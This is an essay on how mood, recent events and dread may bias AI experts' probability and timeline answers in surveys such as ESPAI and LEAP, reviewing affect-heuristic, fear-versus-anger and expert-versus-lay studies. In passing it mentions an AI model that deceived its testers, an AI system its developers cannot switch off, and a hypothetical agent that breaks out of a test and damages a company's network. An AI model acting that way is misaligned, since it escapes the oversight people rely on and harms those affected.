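# Designing expert surveys on AI timelines and risk to limit the influence of mood, recent events and dread

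## What is being asked of AI experts, and where can feelings enter?

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence collect the judgments of AI researchers, and sometimes of other forecasters, about when machines will reach certain abilities and how likely they are to do great harm. One of the largest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts has asked authors at leading AI conferences and journals nearly the same questions since 2016. One question begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also covers any equally lasting and severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 1,321 researchers gave in the autumn of 2023. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

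A researcher who answers the ESPAI question must give a number without the kind of record of past cases that an insurer uses to price fire cover. AI has never caused an extinction, and neither has any technology like it. She can extrapolate trends or look for loose historical parallels, but Grace and colleagues themselves say that nobody has an established method for making such judgments well.

Surveys of AI experts are a form of expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges, where data are lacking. Other fields have used it for decades. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol and colleagues, 2010) defends it as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence, and the organizers of AI surveys make much the same case.

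Two other projects supply much of the evidence on AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts debate threats to humanity with superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has sent regular surveys to 339 experts since June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

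Some of the questions in these projects ask for a timeline forecast, meaning a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100. This means, roughly, a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. Other questions, such as the ESPAI extinction question, ask for a catastrophe probability, meaning the chance a respondent gives to a stated disaster from AI by a stated date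 or ever.

### Kinds of feeling

Psychologists use "affect" to mean any feeling, from a faint sense of good or bad to a definite emotion such as fear. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, describes the weak end of this range as a "faint whisper of emotion", a quick and automatic reaction like the one most people have to the word "treasure" or "hate". The phrase "superhuman AI" presumably prompts a similar reaction in the people who work on it, pleasant for some and unpleasant for others.

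The source of a feeling matters a great deal in a survey. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes incidental affect, whose cause is unrelated to the question, from integral affect, which the thing being judged arouses. If a conference rejects a researcher's paper on the morning she opens the survey, her gloom is incidental. The fear she feels while picturing an AI system that its developers cannot switch off is integral. She may well be unable to tell the two apart. According to the account the paper reviews, when people ask themselves how they feel about something, they take whatever feeling they notice as a reaction to it.

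People use the affect heuristic when they judge how risky or beneficial something is by how they feel about it. For example, a programmer who enjoys working with a coding model might for that reason rate AI as both very useful and not very dangerous. The usual sign is that liking something raises its judged benefit and lowers its judged risk, although risk and benefit tend to rise together in the world. ESPAI's respondents do not appear to have relied only on one overall feeling for or against AI. Among those who thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

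Dread is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated that study with a new American sample. Participants rated thirty activities and technologies on several scales, including one from risks that people "can think about reasonably calmly" to risks they dread at gut level. They judged nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles, which kill and injure far more people. AI was not among the thirty, but extinction through loss of control over AI seems to belong at the extreme end of the scales for lack of control, number of deaths at once and certainty of death. It is therefore reasonable to suspect, but not to conclude, that dread plays a role in this field.

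Availability is the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. It concerns memory more than feeling, though the two often occur together. ESPAI's 2023 round followed a year that had brought ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicized open letters about AI safety. A respondent looking for reasons for concern that autumn had more to recall than two years earlier, even if her own research had taught her nothing new.

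### One answer in six steps

Suppose a researcher with a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, receives the ESPAI invitation. She has to decide to take part, read the question, recall evidence, form a judgment and turn it into a number. The organizers then combine her number with everyone else's.

Feelings can affect whether an expert takes the survey at all. AI Impacts offered around $50 for taking part in its 2023 survey, and about 15% of the people it contacted did so. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", in the hope that neither worry nor scorn about extinction would decide who replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, its leader Katja Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to answer and that a few people refuse because of their opinions, though she thinks both groups are small. Scientific American's *AI Survey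 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he found many of them written from an "AI-doomer" point of view. Irritation like his probably removes some low risk estimates from the sample, and worry may add high ones by making other experts more willing to respond.

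If a respondent does go on, the question's wording shapes what she imagines. ESPAI randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 10% for a version about extinction through "human inability to control" advanced AI, and 5% for the broader version about AI advances in general. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, since every extinction through lost control of AI is also an extinction through AI advances. Lack of control is part of dread, so fear might explain the higher figure. But the narrower wording also gives the reader a cause to imagine, which could raise the number without any fear, and the survey provides no way to separate these explanations. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the survey specified no mechanism by which extinction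 would happen. Without one, a respondent has to imagine her own, and her mood may influence which one she imagines.

Next, the respondent searches her memory. Availability can bias this search, and so can mood. According to Västfjäll and colleagues, one role of affect is to act as a spotlight, directing attention toward some information and away from the rest. If so, an anxious respondent would remember a model that deceived its testers sooner than the many that did what their users asked.

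She then has to weigh what she remembers, but she has no common unit for deciding how much a failed safety test or a respected colleague's reassurance should change her estimate of risk. Feeling can serve as what Västfjäll and colleagues call a common currency, which makes unlike things comparable because each feels better or worse. They add that people rely more on the affect heuristic when they have less capacity to deliberate, so the time people spend on a survey is relevant. Grace says ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, while Murphy and colleagues report a median of 44 minutes for each LEAP survey, in which panelists also write out their reasons. Dietterich doubts that most people who answer surveys like ESPAI carry out a careful risk analysis. A short survey on such a large question leaves room for feeling to replace analysis, though none of this proves that it does.

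A respondent who judges extinction "worryingly possible" still has to turn that judgment into a percentage. Slovic and colleagues describe evidence that strong feelings depend much more on whether something could happen than on how probable it is. For instance, a person's image of winning the lottery is about the same at odds of one in 10 million as at one in 10,000. If extinction works the same way, dread may keep our researcher from typing zero but give her little help in choosing between 1% and 10%. Grace has considered whether people who type 5% mean something far smaller, and replies that anyone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. That is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but it is less convincing for a respondent who had no figure in mind before being asked for one.

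Finally, the organizers combine her answer with the others, which reduces the error from private feelings but not from shared ones. Suppose the moods of 1,000 respondents shift their answers up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The resulting error in the average is about 5/√1000, or 0.16 of a point. If instead all 1,000 have read the same frightening but uninformative story, and each answers 2 points higher because of it, the average rises by the full 2 points, and inviting ten times as many people would not help. The choice between mean and median also matters. ESPAI's mean of 16.2% is far above its median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers, which raise the mean a lot but barely affect the median.

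### When a feeling distorts

A feeling can influence an answer without distorting it. Something distorts an answer when it changes the answer without being evidence about the question. Having a paper rejected is not evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, so if the rejection raises a researcher's estimate of that risk, it has distorted the estimate.

Alarm about AI itself is a harder case. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and damages a real company's network, a researcher who reads the news might be frightened and raise her estimate from 3% to 6%. The incident is evidence about how well developers control their systems, and her fright may simply be how she took that evidence in. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of patients with damage to a part of the brain that joins emotion to reasoning. The patients kept choosing the riskier of two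 financial options, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood it was the worse choice. A survey that stripped out all feeling might therefore get poorer answers. The researcher's rise is distorted only to the extent that it exceeds what a dull written summary of the same facts would have produced, say because the news came with footage of people in panic. Nobody knows how large a rise the facts alone justify, so the clearest evidence of distortion tends to come from causes that plainly have no bearing on the question, such as a bad mood about something else.

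Feelings do not always distort answers toward fear. A researcher who hopes that AI will cure her father's illness has a motive to think it safe. Professional pride could lead someone who wants her field to be powerful to give an earlier timeline, or someone who wants her own skills to be hard to replace to give a later one. When ESPAI asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, AI researchers most often named the category "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of science, health care and management. They may be right, or they may just know the difficulties of their own work better than those of a nurse's work. According to AI Impacts, respondents most often skipped the question about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

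### Why nobody can score the answer yet

The obvious way to check whether feelings have misled forecasters is to compare their forecasts with what happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or does not.

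The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. In its common form for yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year, and it passes. She also gives a 30% chance that a certain AI law will be in force by December, and it is not. Her scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, which average 0.065. Someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25.

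Some AI forecasts can be checked quickly. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task, measured in human working time, an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such cases are still few, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

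Forecasts of extinction are much harder to score, because nobody will be left to score them if it happens. A question about whether AI will ever cause extinction can never resolve as "no", and ESPAI's version with a 100-year limit will resolve only after nearly everyone who answered it has died. Even then, the score would barely separate very different forecasts. If humanity survives the century, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, though the first forecast is fifty times the second and would justify very different policies.

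Researchers can detect distortion without knowing the outcome, which they would need to measure accuracy. They can give two randomly chosen groups the same question and evidence, vary only something irrelevant, such as each group's mood, and compare the answers. If the answers differ, something other than the evidence has influenced at least one group. Both groups may still be wrong about AI for other reasons, even if their answers are the same.

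## Do mood and dread change people's probability judgments?

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of one person's death and then estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. About two million Americans died each year at the time, so a single death was almost no evidence about the totals, yet people who read the report gave higher estimates than people who did not. Johnson and Tversky had expected the rise to be largest for causes similar to the one in the story, but an account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for homicide no more than for natural hazards. A sad story in which nobody died also raised estimates, and a happy story lowered them.

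The homicide result counts against availability as the explanation, because estimates for homicide should have risen most if the story had worked by bringing stabbings to mind. A gloomy mood isn't tied to one subject, so it could make people more pessimistic about any question, perhaps including one about AI. But Johnson and Tversky asked about the frequency of familiar causes of death, which is very different from the chance of a single unprecedented event. Although their design was clever, the size of their effect is less trustworthy because the study predates the preregistered analyses and large online samples in which many social psychology effects have turned out smaller.

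### Does liking something make it seem safer?

Johnson and Tversky studied incidental affect. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) studied the feelings that a hazard itself arouses. They started from the usual sign of the affect heuristic, which is that people who think something is beneficial also tend to think it is safe. If people base both judgments on one overall feeling, hurrying them should strengthen the link, because they have less time to consider risk and benefit separately.

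Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, on 7-point scales. About half had to answer each item within 5.2 seconds, with a countdown clock on the screen. This pressure was mild, since they took about 4.4 seconds per item and the other students took about 5.5. The correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was larger for some items. Students under time pressure who rated alcohol as more beneficial also tended to rate it as much less risky (a correlation of −0.71), while the other students showed no such link (0.07). Time pressure therefore strengthened the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit, but this doesn't mean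 it made hazards seem riskier overall.

In a second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read texts of only one type, which presented risk as high, risk as low, benefit as high or benefit as low. No text covered both risk and benefit. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. Individual answers were less consistent, and only half of the texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction. Where they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the same direction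 in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts and a stricter analysis. Three of the four types of text had the predicted effect on the rating they did not mention.

| Text that participants read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change on the 10-point scale |
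|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Reading that a technology had high benefits made it seem safer, but reading that it had low benefits did not make it seem more dangerous. In the original experiment, too, low-benefit texts did not make nuclear power or food preservatives seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may arouse more feeling than information about benefits. They also suggest that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous, because society would have banned any that were.

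The replication makes the effect fairly secure, but its cause is still uncertain. Efendic and colleagues note that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that feeling links the two ratings. People might hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Or they might rate something like net risk, the harms minus the benefits, so that reading about benefits would lower their risk rating without changing how they felt. The failure of the low-benefit texts doesn't fit that explanation well either. Efendic and colleagues also cite later work in which changing what people recalled affected their risk judgments more than changing how they felt did.

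The American participants also reported how pleasant they felt at the time. The link between risk and benefit was slightly stronger among people in a better mood, which fits the idea that contented people think less hard. Few participants felt bad, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of bad moods.

On this evidence, opening an AI survey with a paragraph on medical breakthroughs might somewhat lower respondents' ratings of risk. It is less clear whether it would also lower the probabilities they give for extinction, because nobody in these experiments gave a probability.

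### Fear and anger

Unpleasant feelings differ in how they affect judged risk. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that frightened people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided risky options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and sought risk. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people.

Lerner and Keltner explain this by the appraisals, or quick readings of a situation, that come with each emotion. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a greater sense of certainty and control. They argue that people carry these appraisals over to the next thing they judge. If they are right, a researcher who is furious at a careless AI company could give a lower risk estimate than a colleague who is frightened by it, even if both have read the same incident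 report.

The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. In three of their four studies, Lerner and Keltner measured how fearful or angry people generally are, rather than inducing either emotion. They used one-tailed tests to defend p-values of 0.055 and 0.08. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated those three studies with 780 Americans, a sample large enough to detect correlations as small as about 0.12. The predicted pattern appeared for optimism about future life events overall, and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for choices between safe and risky options. The theory also failed when Lu and colleagues added hope, a pleasant emotion with little sense of certainty or control. Chambers (2024), the editor who handled the manuscript's peer review, titled his recommendation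 *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

The theory's successes involved ambiguous events, and the arrival of superhuman AI is highly ambiguous. But extinction is also a negative event, and the replication found no support for the theory with negative events. Lu and colleagues also chose not to replicate the original fourth study, which induced emotions, so their results apply more to people who are generally fearful or angry than to temporary fear or anger.

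The best test of induced emotions outside the laboratory is *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), which reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. Fear raised their estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both. Women gave more pessimistic estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of the gap. Jennifer Lerner says in Carnegie Mellon's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* that brief reminders of media stories were enough to produce the effect.

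*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey in which researchers randomly assigned each respondent to a fear, anger or sadness condition. Respondents first wrote about the aspect of the September 11 attacks that made them most afraid, angry or sad. They then saw a picture and heard a recording about the threat of anthrax and bioterrorism (fear), people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks (anger) or a pregnant widow (sadness). Finally, they gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, of several events in the next 12 months.

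This design is closer to an AI survey than the student experiments are, since ordinary adults gave percentages about a frightening subject that most of them understood poorly. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so it is better evidence of a difference between frightened and angry people than of how far either group had moved from its normal view. The emotions were also integral to the subject being judged. A recording about anthrax frightens listeners but also reminds them of a real threat, and people who have just written about the scariest part of an attack can easily recall frightening examples. Part of the apparent effect of fear may therefore be due to information or availability.

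Respondents' absolute estimates were far too high. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), they put the chance that terrorism would directly affect them within a year at 20%, and the chance for the average American at 48%. If the 20% estimate had been accurate, terrorism would have directly affected tens of millions of people. Fear may not have caused most of the overestimate, because the sample also included angry and sad respondents, and many people use percentages loosely when an event is rare and unfamiliar.

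Anger may also distort judgments about remedies. In Medical News Today (2005), Baruch Fischhoff warns that people who let themselves become angry may exaggerate the chance that anti-terror programs will succeed. Similarly, an AI expert who is angry at a company might be too confident that a new safety rule will work. Most surveys of catastrophe risk do not include questions about whether such rules will work.

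### What happens when people notice the source of a mood?

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983) introduced the idea that people mistake a passing mood for a reaction to whatever they are judging. If they do, pointing out the real source of the mood should weaken its effect, a prediction that does not follow from the simpler theory that bad moods make people think more gloomily.

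In their best-known test, Schwarz and Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days and ask how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked casually about the weather, presumably because respondents then attributed their low mood to the rain.

Later researchers have had trouble finding the weather effect. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day of the interview and found no reliable link. In *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (2017), Stevie Yap and colleagues ran nine new tests and found no consistent effect of mood. Schwarz and Clore interviewed fewer than a hundred people by telephone, and an effect that does not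 appear in large samples was probably small or absent in the first place. This also undermines the evidence for the prediction about sources, because if rain does not change people's answers, there is no effect for a question about the rain to remove.

Other evidence gives the idea more support. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a study in which naming their current emotions led people to think about the causes, and the feelings then stopped affecting their judgments of well-being. In another study, sadness and anger biased estimates of how likely sad and angering events were, but the bias reversed among people who put more effort into thinking. The reversal looks like overcorrection, so a warning about mood could introduce an error of its own. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that a vague mood is more likely to affect judgment than a strong emotion with an obvious cause. If so, an expert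 who feels low without knowing why may give more biased survey answers than one who knows that this morning's headline scared her.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the terrorism survey. Its respondents had just written down why they were afraid or angry, yet the emotions were still associated with different estimates. The most likely reason is that the questions were also about terrorism, so noticing the source of the feeling gave respondents no reason to set it aside. An expert who is afraid of AI is in the same position when she answers a question about AI. Later researchers might try reminding experts of the source of their feelings, but this would probably work mainly on incidental moods.

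### How researchers measured dread

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) questioned members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands for *How safe is safe enough?*, the original study of dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber closely followed the same procedure with 83 Americans they recruited online in 2013, and they describe it in detail.

One group of participants ranked the thirty activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got a 20. Another group did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine 7-point scales: how voluntary its risk is, how immediate, how well known to those exposed, how well known to science,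 how controllable, how new, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, how much people dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

Hazards that people rated as killing many at once also tended to score high on gut-level dread and certainty of death. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces such groups of correlated scales with a few composite ones, reduced the nine scales in the 1978 data to two largely independent factors. The dread factor combined catastrophic potential, certainty of death and gut-level dread. The other factor, unknown risk, combined newness, delayed harm, involuntary exposure and lack of knowledge. The same two factors appeared in 2013, and the ranking of the hazards was almost unchanged. The dread factor had become more influential, and lack of control and involuntary exposure contributed more to it than before.

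In *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review in *Science*, Paul Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier laypeople judged it, the more they wanted its risks reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation.

This pattern has held up well, but it comes from comparing hazards with one another, using ratings averaged over people. It therefore does not show that making someone dread a hazard more would raise her estimate of its risk, which an experiment could test. The name "dread factor" also suggests more emotion than the ratings contain. Only one of the nine scales measures a feeling. The other eight measure beliefs about the hazard, some of which are good reasons for concern. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI would be uncontrollable and fatal to everyone is describing a terrible risk, whether or not she feels dread.

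### Probability, concern and demand for regulation

Research on dread and fear has measured at least three things that discussions of "risk perception" often conflate. A stated probability is an estimate of how likely an event is. Concern is how much the event worries someone, which reasonably depends on both how likely it is and how bad it would be. Demand for regulation also depends on other beliefs, such as whether rules would work and whether their costs are acceptable. A researcher can consistently give human extinction a 1% chance, worry about it every day and want strict controls on AI, while a colleague who gives it a 10% chance might oppose those controls because he expects them to move the work to less careful countries.

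In the terrorism survey, Fischhoff and colleagues mixed these outcomes by averaging five "terror risks" into one score. Only one was the chance of being hurt in an attack. The others were the chances of having trouble sleeping because of terrorism, traveling less than usual, screening mail for suspicious items and taking antibiotics for anthrax. A frightened person who expects to sleep badly is probably right, because she is predicting the effect of her own worry.

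Analyzing such outcomes separately can matter. In the same survey, respondents who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher terror risks than those farther away, although the correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude. Distance had no significant relation to the risks of catching flu, being a victim of other violent crime, or dying of any cause. Unlike the general rise in risk estimates that Johnson and Tversky found, this pattern suggests that people near the attacks were thinking about terrorism in particular. Some of them may have reasoned that terrorists return to the same targets.

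Feelings can also change how people respond to a probability without changing the probability itself. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee showed this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), where they told participants the probabilities. In one experiment, students imagined choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When both were certain, 70% chose the money, but when the chance of getting each was 1%, 65% chose the kiss.

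Their experiment with unpleasant outcomes is closer to catastrophe. Some participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. For the $20 loss, the median payment was $1 at a probability of 1% and $18 at 99%. For the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. If payments were proportional to probability, they would be 99 times as high at 99% as at 1%. The median payment was 18 times as high for the money and only about 1.4 times as high for the shock.

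Decision theorists describe this with a weighting function, w. For an outcome with badness v and probability p, a person acts as if the expected harm were w(p) × v instead of p × v. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that for outcomes rich in feeling, w(p) jumps as soon as p rises above zero and then stays fairly flat until p approaches one. The researchers gave participants the probabilities in these experiments, so nobody misjudged them.

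In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offer an alternative explanation that doesn't depend on feeling. They argue that people may neglect the probability of non-monetary outcomes because a shock is harder to multiply by a probability than a sum of money is. Whichever explanation is right, the gap between probability and response limits what we can infer from an AI survey. Strong support for regulation among AI experts would not show that dread had raised their probabilities, and dread could influence the policies they support even if their probabilities were modest. Some respondents may also type 10% when they believe 1%, because 10% better expresses how seriously they want others to take the danger.

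### How far do these findings carry over to AI forecasts?

The most dependable experimental result is that telling people a technology is useful makes them rate it as less risky. The pattern of dread ratings has also held up well, but it is a correlation. Some evidence supports a difference between the effects of fear and anger, mainly on how optimistic people are about their own lives. The evidence on passing moods is the weakest, which is unfortunate because they are the clearest example of feelings that have no bearing on AI.

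Laboratory tasks probably exaggerate how much mood and dread affect experts' probability judgments, because students who rate a hazard every five seconds have little besides their feelings to go on. An AI expert can spend minutes on one probability and draw on years of relevant reading. But the tasks may also understate the effect. People can look up how many Americans die of leukemia, and even half-remembering that figure limits how far a participant's feelings can move her answer, whereas an expert estimating the risk of extinction from AI has no such figure to recall.

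A change of 0.6 on a 10-point rating scale also cannot be converted into percentages, and the conversion would matter a great deal for small probabilities. If fear adds 2 percentage points to an answer, a move from 40% to 42% raises the odds by about 9%, while a move from 0.5% to 2.5% makes them five times as high. Fear might instead multiply everyone's odds by the same amount, in which case it would barely change the percentages given by people who think extinction very unlikely. None of the experiments on fear, anger or liking distinguishes these possibilities, so a survey organizer cannot use them to work out how much of a 5% median is due to dread.

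Mood experiments also work on a shorter time scale than AI surveys. Researchers induce a mood and ask for a judgment minutes later, usually about present risks or the coming year. AI surveys ask about events decades away, which may arouse less feeling in most people. But some experts have worried about AI for much of their careers, and a ten-minute experiment can't reproduce that. Long worry may have given these experts better arguments as well as stronger feelings. The students and members of the public in these studies had no comparable expertise that could have corrected or supported their reactions.

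## Are experts less affected than other people?

In his 1987 review of research on dread, Paul Slovic also wrote that laypeople's judgments of risk followed the dread factor but experts' judgments did not. Experts seemed to equate a technology's riskiness with its expected annual deaths. If AI researchers judge risk the same way, dread should affect an AI survey much less than the findings about students and the general public suggest.

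The claim that experts are less affected rests mainly on *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. They had four groups rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a service club called the Active Club, and 15 professional risk assessors. For 25 of the thirty, they also found technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' average ratings followed these estimates very closely, and the laypeople's ratings did so only moderately. For League members and students, ratings of dread and deadliness, together with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted risk judgments almost perfectly. The experts' judgments had no relation to dread or to any of the other eight characteristics they rated. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest,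 while the experts ranked it 20th.

The experts knew that people dread nuclear power. All four groups gave it similar scores on the nine scales, at or near the bad end of each. But on the dread scale, respondents rated how people in general feel about a hazard, so the answers don't show whether the experts felt any dread themselves.

Fifteen people is very little support for such a well-known claim. They included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist, and nobody is an expert on all the hazards they rated, which included handguns, food coloring and mountain climbing. The result may also be partly due to the two groups understanding the word "risk" differently. Professional risk assessors may take it as a technical term for annual deaths, while League members may take it to mean how bad something is. If so, the groups answered different questions, and they might have agreed if the researchers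 had asked both for a probability.

In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) later reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences. In the American terrorism survey, men gave lower risk estimates than women, so a mostly male group of experts may give lower ratings than the public for reasons unrelated to what they know. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, knew of only one earlier study that had checked both groups against actual death rates. Its experts came closer than laypeople, but they too were a mixed group of 15.

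Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge a risk to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it. This matters for AI surveys because many respondents help build the systems in question. They may have good reasons for a lower estimate, such as knowing about safeguards that outsiders don't. They may also find it unpleasant to think of their own work as dangerous.

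Even if Slovic was right about his 15 experts, they had death statistics to follow, and experts on extinction from AI do not.

### Toxicologists and chemicals they dislike

Slovic and colleagues later looked for the affect heuristic within a single profession. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (2004) describes two studies of members of the British Toxicological Society. In the first, the toxicologists showed the same inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit that laypeople show. In the second, they quickly rated how good or bad 30 chemical items seemed to them, including benzene, aspirin and secondhand smoke. They then judged the risk from exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator.

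At such low doses all the risks should be close to zero, so there should be little variation for feelings to predict. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to rate chemicals as riskier when they felt worse about them. The median correlation between feeling and risk was −0.50. Toxicologists spend their careers studying how harm depends on dose, so this is some of the best evidence that training does not remove the affect heuristic.

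It still doesn't prove that feeling caused the ratings. A toxicologist may dislike benzene because she knows what it does to bone marrow. Some scientists also think certain carcinogens have no completely safe dose, so rating benzene slightly higher than aspirin would be a reasoned opinion for them. The toxicologists also gave their gut reactions before they judged the risks, which may have encouraged them to make the two consistent. Still, toxicologists are probably not unusual, since clinicians also react differently to the same risk when it is presented in a different format.

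### People who forecast for a living

Financial analysts and company managers are a harder test of whether mood and recent events sway experts. They repeatedly make similar judgments, usually learn within months how things turned out, and can lose money or reputation if they do badly. Practice and feedback should make them less susceptible than an AI researcher who answers one question about the year 2100.

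*Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) compared companies near an area struck by a hurricane with companies farther away. Managers of the nearby companies held more cash afterwards and wrote more about hurricane risk in their official filings, even though their actual risk had not changed. Both effects disappeared over time. Dessaint and Matray describe the gap between perceived and actual risk as large and conclude that the managers held more cash than was good for their companies. The obvious explanation is availability, because the managers had just been reminded of what a hurricane can do. Some of them may also have been frightened, but the study did not measure what they felt.

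A change of mood is a more natural explanation when the event has nothing to do with the forecast. In *Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts* (2021), Carina Cuculiza and colleagues found that stock analysts who worked near a terrorist attack or mass shooting went on to issue more pessimistic earnings forecasts than the consensus. An attack in an analyst's city is almost no evidence about the profits of a company based elsewhere, so this looks like the effect Johnson and Tversky found, but in professionals. In their study, a sad story made people gloomier about unrelated causes of death.

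The shift did not necessarily make the forecasts worse. Analysts tend to be too optimistic when forecasting many months ahead, so some extra pessimism could make their forecasts more accurate by accident. Similarly, if experts are generally too relaxed about AI, a frightening story could make their survey estimates more accurate, even though it would be a bad reason to change them.

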